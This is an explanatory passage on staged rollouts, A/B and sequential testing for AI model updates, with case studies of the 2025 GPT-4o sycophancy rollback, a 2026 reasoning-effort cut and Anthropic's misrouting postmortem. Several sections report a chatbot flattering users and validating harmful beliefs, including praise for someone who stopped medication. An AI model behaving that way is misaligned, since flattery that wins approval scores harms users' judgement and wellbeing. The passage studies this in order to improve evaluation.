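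Such a test can be very small if it covers the right task. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added general-purpose rules to the instructions of a small open model, Qwen 2.5, and ran 30 test cases per task. When the model answered questions from supplied documents, the number of answers that met the citation and content requirements fell from 26 to 9. Thirty cases were enough to detect such a large drop, and no user had to be exposed to it. In a trial with 25 prompts, Chishti and colleagues found that Claude models handled database and login code consistently from version to version but drifted on tasks that required strictly formatted output. A single score over all 25 prompts would have made that difference harder to see.

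An average can also conceal harm when the harmed users don't form a separate group. Netflix measures the delay between pressing play and the start of a film. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, point out that the average delay can stay the same while more people have very long waits. An extra second matters little to someone with a fast connection but may drive away someone who was already waiting too long. The paper's test therefore compares the whole distribution of delays under the old and new versions, so engineers notice when only the slowest cases get slower.

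### Harm that comes too late, and users who come too seldom

Marta checks her schedule on Fridays. If her provider gives a faulty update to 1% of users on Monday and to everyone on Wednesday, she can't encounter the fault during the test, even if she is randomly placed in the canary group. If she gets a wrong answer on Friday, Tom works his short night more than a week later, and any complaint comes after that. Bad advice about health, money or relationships can take much longer to cause problems.

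*On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) shows that short tests over-represent the most active users. Imagine a website with 100 people who visit daily and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test reaches about 150 people, and two-thirds of them are daily visitors, although they make up only half of the audience. If many of a service's users rarely visit, doubling the length of the test only halves the bias. Someone who uses a chatbot once a week has a two-in-seven chance of appearing in a 48-hour test, while a daily user is certain to appear.

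A first group made up mostly of frequent users finds the faults that bother frequent users. Occasional users avoid the early test but then get a version that hardly anyone like them has tried.

Early results can also mislead, because people may dislike a new design at first and then get used to it, or enjoy a novelty that soon wears off. LinkedIn's guidance in *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) is therefore to spend at least a week at the main measuring stage, and longer when first reactions fade. For a few experiments, LinkedIn also keeps about 5% of users on the old version for a month or more to learn whether the measured effect lasts. A chatbot provider could use such a group to look for harms that emerge slowly, although by then about 95% of users would already have the new version.

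### Metrics that don't measure the harm

A test can detect a harm only if the harm changes something the provider measures. When the new version compliments Marta on a well-balanced week, she has no reason to click thumbs-down and may even click thumbs-up.

In that case a larger test makes the provider more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when the few users in its A/B test liked a GPT-4o update that it later withdrew for flattering people. The blog post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* predicts that if companies keep choosing the versions that do best in A/B tests, they will end up selecting models that keep people coming back, whether or not that is good for them. It also proposes ways to measure this effect. The mechanism is plausible wherever the metric is continued use, because that metric doesn't distinguish users who have become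 too dependent on a chatbot from users who are well served by it.

Copilot's developers combine A/B tests with hands-on testing by their own staff because they think no single metric captures the whole experience. They also have an advantage over developers of general chatbots, because a programmer accepts or dismisses each suggestion within seconds and the software can record whether the accepted code is still there later. There is no similar record for a chatbot's advice about a rash or a lease.

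### Volunteers are not typical users

The rule of three and the power formula both assume that the people in the test resemble the people who get the update later. An opt-in beta breaks this assumption, and adding more volunteers doesn't fix it.

*Characterizing the Differences Between Pre- and Post- Release Versions of Software* (Li, Kivett and colleagues, 2011) studied crashes and usage among millions of Windows users. It examined 18 characteristics of how people used their machines. The five that mattered most for reliability included the number of programs a person ran, whether Windows had come installed on the computer, and membership in two particular language or regional groups. All five differed between beta testers and later users. Adjusting for these differences made predictions of quality after release about 59% more accurate. So a company can correct for much of the bias if it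 has measured the relevant traits.

Mozilla's *Test Pilot Surveys* show how lopsided a volunteer group can be. About 95% of the Firefox beta users who answered one survey were male. More than 30,000 people responded, but they were only about 7% of beta users, who had themselves volunteered to test the browser. Mozilla ran the survey partly to learn which kinds of users it still needed to recruit. In another case, fewer than 3% of the people Mozilla asked agreed to share performance data, and its analysts wondered whether those few resembled everyone else. They could partly check this because every copy of Firefox reported its operating system, version and extensions.

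Volunteers are useful because they report problems. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for users who want to give direct feedback. If volunteers report one problem in ten and ordinary users report one in a hundred, 500,000 volunteers would produce as many reports as 5 million ordinary users, but only about faults that volunteers run into.

Early users can also be unrepresentative without having volunteered to test anything. The Windows update that deleted files went first to people who had clicked "check for updates", who presumably wanted a new version more than most. OpenAI's Pro subscribers, who often get new models first, are not typical either. Choosing test users by location can cause the same problem. Uber engineers Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019) warn in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* that testing a feature in a couple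 of cities and then releasing it everywhere may harm people whom the test barely included.

### Checking often without raising false alarms

Engineers want to check the results constantly during a rollout so that they can stop a bad update early, but an ordinary statistical test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if they run it once, at a time fixed in advance. If they run it ten times at regular intervals as the data come in, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%, and after enough false alarms people stop trusting the test. Lindon and colleagues saw developers at Netflix check results repeatedly in this way and then search for faults that didn't exist.

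Sequential tests solve the problem. They demand stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level however often anyone checks. The Netflix version puts a margin of error around the measured share of viewers whose delay falls below any given length, and raises the alarm when the margins for the old and new software no longer overlap at some length. For a single look at n observations with false-alarm rate α, the margin is

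√(ln(2/α) / 2n)

For unlimited looks it becomes

0.85 × √((ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n)

With 10,000 observations and α at 5%, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points if analysts check the results once, and about 2.8 if they can check at any time, as often as they like. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, analysts who can check at any time need roughly four times as many observations for the same precision.

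The trade-off is well worth it for serious faults. In one Netflix test, a bug stopped some devices from playing anything, and the sequential method detected it in about 11 seconds. In another, the method took about 65 seconds to detect a slower start to playback. The company's older, fixed-size tests would have needed 30 minutes or more. The method also lets engineers stop the test and approve the release once the margins are narrow enough to exclude any difference that matters.

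Two refinements make such tests more practical. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) shows that adjusting statistically for other differences between devices shortens a canary test further. Zhao and colleagues account for one person producing many observations. Treating these as independent overstates the evidence. In Uber's trials with real data, which checked the results every hour for a week, this pushed the false alarm rate above the intended 5%. Uber therefore splits users at random into ten parts, recalculates the result with each part left out in turn, and uses the variation to estimate the uncertainty. A chatbot provider that counts messages faces the same problem, because one angry user can send fifty messages.

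Sequential testing makes the best use of the signals that arrive, but it can't increase their number. Netflix gets a stream of events from every device, and Lindon and colleagues note that the test takes longer where events are scarce, as on a rarely used device. If a canary group averages one recognized report every two weeks, checking the data every second won't produce more reports.

### Is 5–10% of traffic for a day or two enough?

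Commey advises companies that build products on language models to send a changed prompt to 5–10% of traffic at first, watch response times, errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and roll back if the figures get worse. This approach is common, but how well it works depends on the fault and the size of the service.

A first group of 5% of users is more than enough to reveal crashes and slow responses. Netflix caught such faults in about a minute, and a large service would expose far fewer people by starting at well under 5%.

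For the harm that affects 1 user in 100,000 a week, the advice gives mixed results even with 500 million users. If harm occurs evenly through the week and 1 case in 100 is recognized, a test on 5% of traffic for 24 hours has a 30% chance of producing at least one signal. Testing on 10% for 48 hours raises the chance to 76%. Both figures assume that people complain immediately. If they take three days, either test ends before the first complaint arrives.

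Harm concentrated in a small group of users is even harder to detect. Five percent of 500 million weekly users is 25 million, enough to detect a complaint rate of 1.01%, but many of them won't appear within a day or two. LinkedIn has millions of daily visitors and still runs short of users for its experiments, because 60% of those experiments affect fewer than 10% of active users and some of its metrics vary widely from person to person.

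A small company learns much less. If it has 100,000 users, a 5% group has 5,000 members. Even if the company recognized every case of harm, finding none in this group would rule out only harm rates above about 1 in 1,700. If it recognizes 1 case in 100, it could find none even if the update harmed 6% of its users.

At a company with 100,000 customers, a harm that affects 1 in 100,000 users would affect only about one person. But if a thousand companies of that size use the same model, about a thousand people would be harmed. No company would see a pattern in its single case, and only the model's provider is in a position to connect them.

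### What staging changes

The total harm from a faulty update is the harm that occurs before the provider recognizes a signal of the problem, plus the harm that occurs while the provider responds.

The size of the first group does not affect how many people are harmed, on average, by the time of the first recognized report. If 1 case in 100 leads to a recognized report, an average of 100 people are harmed up to and including the first such case, whether 1% of users have the update or all of them do. Reaching that case just takes longer with a smaller group. But the harm during the response is proportional to the number of people who have the update. The table applies this to a service with 500 million weekly users and a weekly harm rate of 1 in 100,000. It assumes a two-day response, with one day to decide and one to roll back. OpenAI's rollback in 2025 took about a day.

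| | 1% of users | 10% of users | All users at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to the first recognized report | 14 days | 34 hours | 3.4 hours |
| People harmed by then | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| People harmed during the response | 14 | 143 | 1,429 |
| Total harmed | 114 | 243 | 1,529 |

Holding the update at 1% prevents more than nine-tenths of the harm, nearly all of it in the response period. Users outside the canary group face no risk, but those in it do worse than under an immediate full release. Each member's risk is about 1 in 44,000, compared with 1 in 330,000 if everyone had received the update together, because the group is exposed to the fault for two weeks until enough of its members have been harmed.

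These benefits also depend on waiting longer than most providers probably will. If the provider expands to everyone after one quiet week, the average total rises to about 970 people, because the week has a 61% chance of being quiet. Staging then prevents only about a third of the harm.

A faster schedule depends on users reporting problems promptly. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which a feature goes to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% of users on five successive days. With the harm rate above and instant reports, there is about an 84% chance of a signal by the end of the third day, before the update reaches half of the users. If reports take two days to arrive, signals from the third day appear on the fifth, when everyone already has the update. Each step should therefore last at least as long as people usually need to notice a problem and report it.

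A larger test group can also be the safer choice. Xu and colleagues describe a change that costs LinkedIn 1% of revenue. At 10% of traffic, the loss is too small to detect even in two weeks, while two days at 50% would reveal it. The longer test also does more damage, since 14 days at 10% equals 1.4 days of full exposure and two days at 50% equals one. An even split gives the most precise comparison for a given number of users, so LinkedIn tells its teams to move to 50% as soon as they judge the risk to be small. That rule suits revenue losses, which are spread thinly and easy to count. It would suit a chatbot that might be giving dangerous medical advice poorly, because the provider can't assume that two days at 50% would reveal the problem.

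Fewer people are harmed before the first signal only if the company recognizes a larger share of cases. If it recognizes 1 in 10, about 10 people are harmed before that signal instead of 100, and a first group of 1% of users produces the signal in a day and a half.

### The same people every time, or new ones

A provider that updates its model 20 times a year can use the same canary group each time or draw a new one. Suppose the group is 1% of users and 10% of the updates are faulty. A member of a fixed group would get all 20 updates early, including an average of 2 faulty ones a year. If the provider draws a new group at random for each update, each user would get an average of 0.02 faulty updates early per year, or one every 50 years.

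The total number of exposures is the same in both cases, 10 million a year on a service with 500 million users. Only their distribution differs. With a fixed group, 5 million people meet all of the faulty early updates and 495 million meet none. With redrawing, about 2% of users meet one in a given year, and only about 1 in 5,000 meets two or more. (Whether a fixed group is unfair also depends on what its members agreed to and what they get in return.)

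A fixed group has practical advantages because its members come to know the product's quirks and learn how to report faults. But faults also drive some members away, which biases the evidence. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) gives the extreme case of a bug so bad that the people who encounter it don't return for the next stage of the test. After several faulty updates, a fixed group would consist of the users who minded least, and the provider would get fewer complaints from them about the next fault.

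Large companies have studied the reuse of test groups mainly for its effect on accuracy. Some sort their users at random into many small buckets and assign whole buckets to experiments. *Statistical Properties of Exclusive and Non-exclusive Online Randomized Experiments using Bucket Reuse* (2020) finds no statistical reason to reshuffle users into new buckets, as long as there are enough buckets and the aim is to estimate an average effect. Each experiment still splits users at random between the old and new versions, so any lasting effects of earlier experiments are spread about equally between the two groups. This result doesn't support a permanent canary group, since a provider can keep the same buckets for years and still choose different ones for each early release.

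Any provider that runs A/B tests already assigns users at random, so it could randomly choose a new first group for each update. But many first groups stay the same because a plan or setting determines who is in them. Pro subscribers, organizations on Google's Rapid Release track and programmers on Claude Code's "latest" channel keep getting updates first until they switch plans or someone changes the setting.

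## Experiments on users: the 2025 GPT-4o update and the 2026 reasoning cut

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had done well in an A/B test. The update had made ChatGPT's default model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The test had a proper comparison group but measured the wrong things. In July 2026 the company temporarily lowered the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Sol to trace unexpected usage, and users complained that nobody had told them. This experiment may not have had a comparison group.

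### How the GPT-4o update passed review

By then GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch in May 2024. For each one, OpenAI tested many small changes to training separately and then combined them into a single candidate. The April candidate combined changes to the model's memory, data and use of feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model writes answers and software adjusts its weights to make the kinds of answers that score well more likely.

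In its early assessment, OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. The changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

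A modest change in how training weights its signals can reverse a model's behavior. In a made-up example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training then pushes the model toward flattery in every similar conversation.

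OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI ran offline tests of math, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had narrowed many candidates to a handful, which they gave to some users. The winner was known inside the company as HH. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, how often people returned had become an important measure at OpenAI.

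Staff also tried the model by hand, in what the company calls "vibe checks". According to OpenAI, some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. The Times, however, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to prolong conversations. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

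The difference matters for what OpenAI should have fixed. If the testers felt only a vague unease, the company needed a better way to detect the fault, but if they had already named it, the company had detected it and then gave the numbers more weight than its own experts. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the update because the test users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

### From release to rollback

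| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins the rollout |
| Friday, April 25 | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI begins a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday, April 29 | The rollback is complete for free users, but paying users are still waiting |

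On the last day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the update was "100% rolled back for free users" and that paying users would follow, "hopefully later today" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*). Altman gave no reason for putting free users first. OpenAI said it took a day over the rollback to keep the service stable, which explains the pace but not the order. Subscribers kept the faulty version for some hours longer, probably in a milder form because of Sunday's change to the system prompt.

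After the A/B test, OpenAI hardly staged the update, which went from its first users to all of them in about a day. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but it might not have caught the fault, because the metrics OpenAI was watching looked good. Public ridicule seems to have done more to reveal the fault. Users posted screenshots of absurd replies, including one in which the chatbot encouraged a person who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet".

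People liked the model in a test but mocked it a few days later. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, compared it to New Coke, the sweeter recipe that Coca-Cola introduced in 1985 after it did well in taste tests and soon had to back away from. She guessed that a flattering answer wins when people see two answers side by side but becomes tiresome when every answer flatters. The reaction probably had a social cause too. People in a small test usually don't know that they have a different version and can't easily find each other. Once everyone has the same version, they can compare replies and see that the chatbot flatters them all.

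OpenAI rolled users back to a late-March update, known internally as GG, that had the same fault. Altman had already written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to go back further because GG had improved the model's math, science and coding. GG was again the default for hundreds of millions of people, and OpenAI did not release a less flattering default, GPT-5, until August.

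### Harm in the same period

It is much harder to establish whom the update harmed than when it happened. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects replies that users reported, including one that praised a person who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. These reports are evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but they don't establish what the users did next, and some people were deliberately provoking the chatbot.

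The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. But some of the cases fall outside the few days when HH was in use, and a list of cases can't show how many of these crises would have happened anyway.

By November 2025, OpenAI also faced five wrongful-death lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT caused the deaths. In one suit, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, blame his conversations with the chatbot. He had begun talking to it about suicide in March, so the April update can't explain how those conversations started. After the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. That acknowledgment was not an admission of liability.

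The company had little data of its own on such harm. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. In March, a month before the A/B test users approved of HH, the company did get a warning. Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

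OpenAI had also taken part in research that should have raised doubts about treating return visits as a sign of success. Its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people as they used the chatbot daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes, though heavy use may be a result of loneliness as much as a cause of it.

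### Do people prefer a flattering chatbot?

Randomized experiments outside the company help explain why approval scores missed the problem. The best-known study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in the place of someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read a reply that either took their side or criticized them. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages.

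In the live conversations, people who got the flattering chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. These effects were larger in the imagined disputes, up to 62% and 28%. Participants still rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They were also 13% more inclined to use the same chatbot again, both in the live conversations and in the one imagined-dispute experiment with a reported percentage.

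Quality ratings and return visits are close to what OpenAI measured in April 2025, and the flattering chatbot scores higher on both. The harm it does appears only in the answers to questions that aren't part of a product test, and some of that harm falls on the other person in the dispute, who can't rate the conversation.

The critical chatbot used for comparison was harsh, though. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, which describes the methods more fully, the researchers instructed it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They didn't include a neutral chatbot, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. So the experiments show that people prefer support to condemnation, but not that they prefer an even more flattering model to an ordinary one, which was the choice in OpenAI's A/B test.

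In the preprint, the flattering replies to the imagined disputes came from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, released months before HH. If a provider goes back to an older version to remove sycophancy, that version may be sycophantic too.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two were told to flatter, either mildly or strongly. They first measured how well each version stuck to the truth when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed political topics with one of the four versions, and 198 others got help with their emails.

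| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Users' ratings in the discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Told to be accurate | 81.9% | Lowest for respect and satisfaction; less trusted than the ordinary version |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | Highest average satisfaction and trust |
| Told to flatter mildly | 44.7% | No significant difference from the ordinary version |
| Told to flatter strongly | 8.7% | No significant difference from the ordinary version |

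The last row should worry anyone who relies on approval scores. Accuracy under pressure fell from about 60% to 9%, but users' ratings didn't clearly reflect the drop. With around 50 people per version in the discussions, the study could easily have missed a small difference in ratings that a company with millions of users would detect. But even a statistically solid small difference would hardly show how much worse the model had become. Naveed and Fain also varied tone and agreement together, so they can't tell whether people disliked the accurate version for disagreeing or for how it disagreed.

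The email task is somewhat reassuring because the final emails were about equally good whichever version had given the feedback, but the task may have been too easy to show a difference.

A larger study suggests the opposite preference. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 kinds of economic and social tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Some first talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one that the researchers had told to be more sycophantic, and some to none. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again in a choice with real consequences, though the evidence for this is weaker.

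The ordinary chatbot was itself sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported what the user was already inclined to do. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they talked to it than if they talked to no chatbot. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite. Extra sycophancy reduced this convergence but didn't leave people further apart than they would have been without advice.

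These results conflict less than they appear to. People seem to rate a chatbot lower when it disagrees with them, as in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Naveed and Fain, but making an already agreeable chatbot more flattering doesn't raise its ratings and may lower them. The subject probably matters too, since someone deciding how to invest wants information, while someone who has just had a fight with a sister may want an ally. OpenAI's own test is the exception, because ordinary users preferred HH, a more flattering version. The company hasn't published the margin, and HH differed from its rivals in other ways, so flattery may not be the only reason it won.

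### Asking a better question

Complaints might reveal flattery that ratings miss, but only if users recognize it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), novices worked on technical problems with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. They largely failed to notice how sycophancy affected the answers. One participant thought the sycophantic chatbot had been less useful because of their own uninformed questions. Another gave the less sycophantic chatbot a low reliability score because it had contradicted their mistaken theory about the task. In a product like ChatGPT, that would be a thumbs-down for a correct answer, and the training method OpenAI introduced in April 2025 would count it against similar answers.

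People can recognize sycophancy when asked about it directly. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots on uncritical agreement, fawning and excitement. The chatbots built to be sycophantic scored 2.32 standard deviations higher than the others. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of one of the others about 95% of the time.

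The gap between two successive versions of a real product would be much smaller. But detecting even a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, with the usual 80% power, would take only about 1,600 ratings per version. OpenAI had more than enough users in 2025 to run such a test, but it lacked the question to ask.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, treat personality and reliability problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results looked good, and give more weight to its expert testers. It also said it would sometimes run an opt-in "alpha" phase before a launch, announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations. In its first statement, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities.

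Three months later, Georgetown Law found that outsiders couldn't verify whether OpenAI had carried out its fixes, because the company had published only high-level summaries. Georgetown Law also asked how OpenAI had informed the people who received the faulty answers. A few of the promises have since become easier to check.

Users can now choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". At launch, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) disclosed that the new model goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. There is also indirect evidence that OpenAI has worked on sycophancy. It built GPT-5 to be less validating, and when Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025, they found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

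The closest thing to the alpha phase in OpenAI's published rules is the Early Model Access setting for organizations, which wouldn't have included people who use ChatGPT for personal advice. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced an equivalent for individual subscribers.

There is also reason to doubt the promise to value long-term satisfaction. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. According to four employees, his message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A similar measure, the rate at which users returned, had helped HH win, although a company can pursue such a goal and still test for flattery.

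### The July 2026 reasoning cut

OpenAI's promise to announce even subtle changes was tested the following summer. After the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, demand was higher than the company expected. Over the next few days, users noticed that a hidden setting, which they believed controlled the model's reasoning effort, had dropped from 960 to 128.

According to the fullest public account, a report by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, OpenAI said it had temporarily lowered the reasoning effort to trace the cause of unexpected usage, and denied deliberately downgrading the model. Users objected that nobody had told them. Their complaint could be valid even if OpenAI's explanation is true, because anyone whose requests ran at the lower setting got less reasoning than before under the same model name.

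The size of the cut in computation is uncertain. It would be 87% if computation were proportional to the hidden number, but it may not be, since the levels that OpenAI documents have names instead of numbers. Many questions also need little reasoning, and the answers to those may not have changed.

On July 12, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux announced changes to make GPT-5.6 Sol "more efficient across the board", so that people would use up less of their allowance (Willison, 2026). He said OpenAI would quantify the impact and share it. It isn't clear whether these changes included the lower reasoning effort. If they did, OpenAI told subscribers about the benefit but not that the model might reason less about their questions.

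OpenAI also does not appear to have published the share of users affected. Sottiaux put the number of active users at 6 million in a post about Codex and the agent ChatGPT Work. A test on 1% of them would involve 60,000 people, and "across the board" would mean all 6 million. In either case, most would have been paying customers, because OpenAI offered Sol in ChatGPT only on paid plans.

Users' impressions are hard to interpret because other things were changing in the same week. Vaughan (2026), in *The 272K Reality*, reports that on July 13 OpenAI cut the amount of text GPT-5.6 Sol could use at once in Codex from 353,400 tokens (short pieces of words) to 258,400. Vaughan also relays one user's measurements showing that, between July 12 and July 19, the average response time rose from about 18 seconds to 59, and the time within which nine in ten requests finished rose from 33 seconds to 154.

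Any of these changes could explain why a programmer found Codex worse that week. The cut in reasoning effort probably didn't cause the slower responses, since a model that reasons less should answer sooner. Vaughan suggests, among other possible causes, that more users were overloading the servers.

The same overlap would have complicated OpenAI's own inquiry. eWeek's *OpenAI Temporarily Expands GPT-5.6 Sol Access for Paid Users* (2026) reports that the company had lifted the model's five-hour usage limit for eligible subscribers and reset their quotas. Suppose lifting the limit raised usage by 30% while lower reasoning effort reduced it by 40%. Someone comparing the weeks before and after would see usage fall by only 22% (1.3 × 0.6 = 0.78) and underestimate the effect of reasoning effort by almost half.

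Random assignment would have solved this. If OpenAI had lowered the setting for a randomly chosen half of its users, the lifted limit would have affected both halves alike, and the difference between them would have shown the effect of the setting alone. The other half would also have kept the higher setting. OpenAI may have done this, but it is not known to have said so publicly.

When users complained in 2025 that Codex had become worse, OpenAI's engineers began by reducing the number of things that could differ between requests, because a fault is hard to trace when many things vary at once. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, they removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a piece of software on or off for particular users, and were removing 80 more. They also improved the feedback tool so that they could trace a problematic conversation to the machine that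 had processed it.

Even a well-designed version of the July experiment would have measured usage, but the drawback for users was lower-quality answers. If Marta had subscribed and uploaded her staff schedule that Friday, a model on the lower setting might have missed Tom's short night. OpenAI would have recorded her request as one that used less computation.

### What random assignment can show

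Random assignment makes two groups alike on average in everything except the version they get, including traits that nobody has recorded. If the groups are large enough, a difference between them must come from the version. Reading complaints can't establish that the version is the cause, which is why A/B tests belong in a review process despite what happened in April 2025.

But the test measures the effect of all the changes in HH together, so OpenAI could learn that users preferred HH without learning which change they liked. Testing the changes one at a time didn't help, because the problem seems to have come from the combination. A company needs eight versions to test every combination of three changes, and 1,024 for ten changes. No provider will test that many on users, so providers have to look for bad combinations offline.

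Cheng and colleagues asked participants whether they would apologize in an imagined dispute and read the messages they wrote to the other person. This let them find a harm that approval scores miss. An apology or an admission of fault appeared in 75% of the messages written after a critical reply, compared with 50% of those written after a flattering one. A provider can't read its users' private messages to other people, but it could ask a random sample of users whether the chatbot ever tells them they are wrong.

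The harder limit is that these experiments cover too little time. OpenAI admitted that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT evolves. The outside experiments were also short. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions immediately after a single conversation, and Naveed and Fain's discussions averaged between three and four exchanges. The month-long study with MIT shows that researchers can follow people for longer.

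## Incident reports: who was hit and how long it took to notice

When a routine change introduces a fault, engineers don't have the ready-made comparison group that an A/B test provides, so they have to work out afterward which users were affected and when. They sometimes publish their findings as a postmortem, a technical account of what went wrong. Anthropic has written two about Claude, one on faults in August and September 2025 and one on the Claude Code problems of spring 2026. Both times, users complained before the company understood what was happening.

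### Misrouted requests in August 2025

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. The company had set up those servers for an upcoming option with much longer inputs, and they gave worse answers to ordinary requests. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

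About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted, although the misrouted share of requests was only 0.8%. The share of users is higher because a coding agent sends many requests. If the software routes each request independently, a person who sends 45 requests has about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted (1 − 0.992^45). At the worst hour's rate of 16%, two requests carry about the same risk (1 − 0.84² = 29%).

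Anthropic's routing, however, was "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a request, the same server was likely to answer the follow-ups. Stickiness spreads the same number of bad answers over fewer people. Suppose 1,000 programmers send 45 requests each, and 360 of those 45,000 requests go to the wrong server. If each request is routed independently, about 300 programmers get a bad answer, and most of them get only one. If each programmer instead works in three sessions of 15 requests, and a session never changes servers, only about 24 programmers get any bad answers, but nearly all of them get 15 in a row.

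Those 24 people get bad responses for an afternoon, while colleagues using the same model under the same name see nothing wrong, so their complaints are easy to dismiss. It also follows that sticky routing can reach 30% of users only if people start many sessions or the misrouting rate is high, as it was at the end of August.

Occasional users ran a much smaller risk. If Marta had used Sonnet 4 to check her staff schedule on the four Fridays between August 5 and September 4, she would have had about a 3% chance of a misrouted request at the initial rate. She would also have been less likely to notice one without a run of bad answers to make her suspicious.

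Customers who used Claude through another company's cloud service did better still. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Someone sending 45 independently routed requests would have had about an 8% chance of at least one being misrouted at Bedrock's peak, and less than a 1 in 5,000 chance on Vertex AI. Their risk was lower because the fault happened to lie in infrastructure that served them differently. They were buying the same model, and hadn't asked for slower updates or pinned anything that would have protected them.

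### Why a month passed before the first fix

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It deployed a fix for the routing on September 4, thirty days after the fault began.

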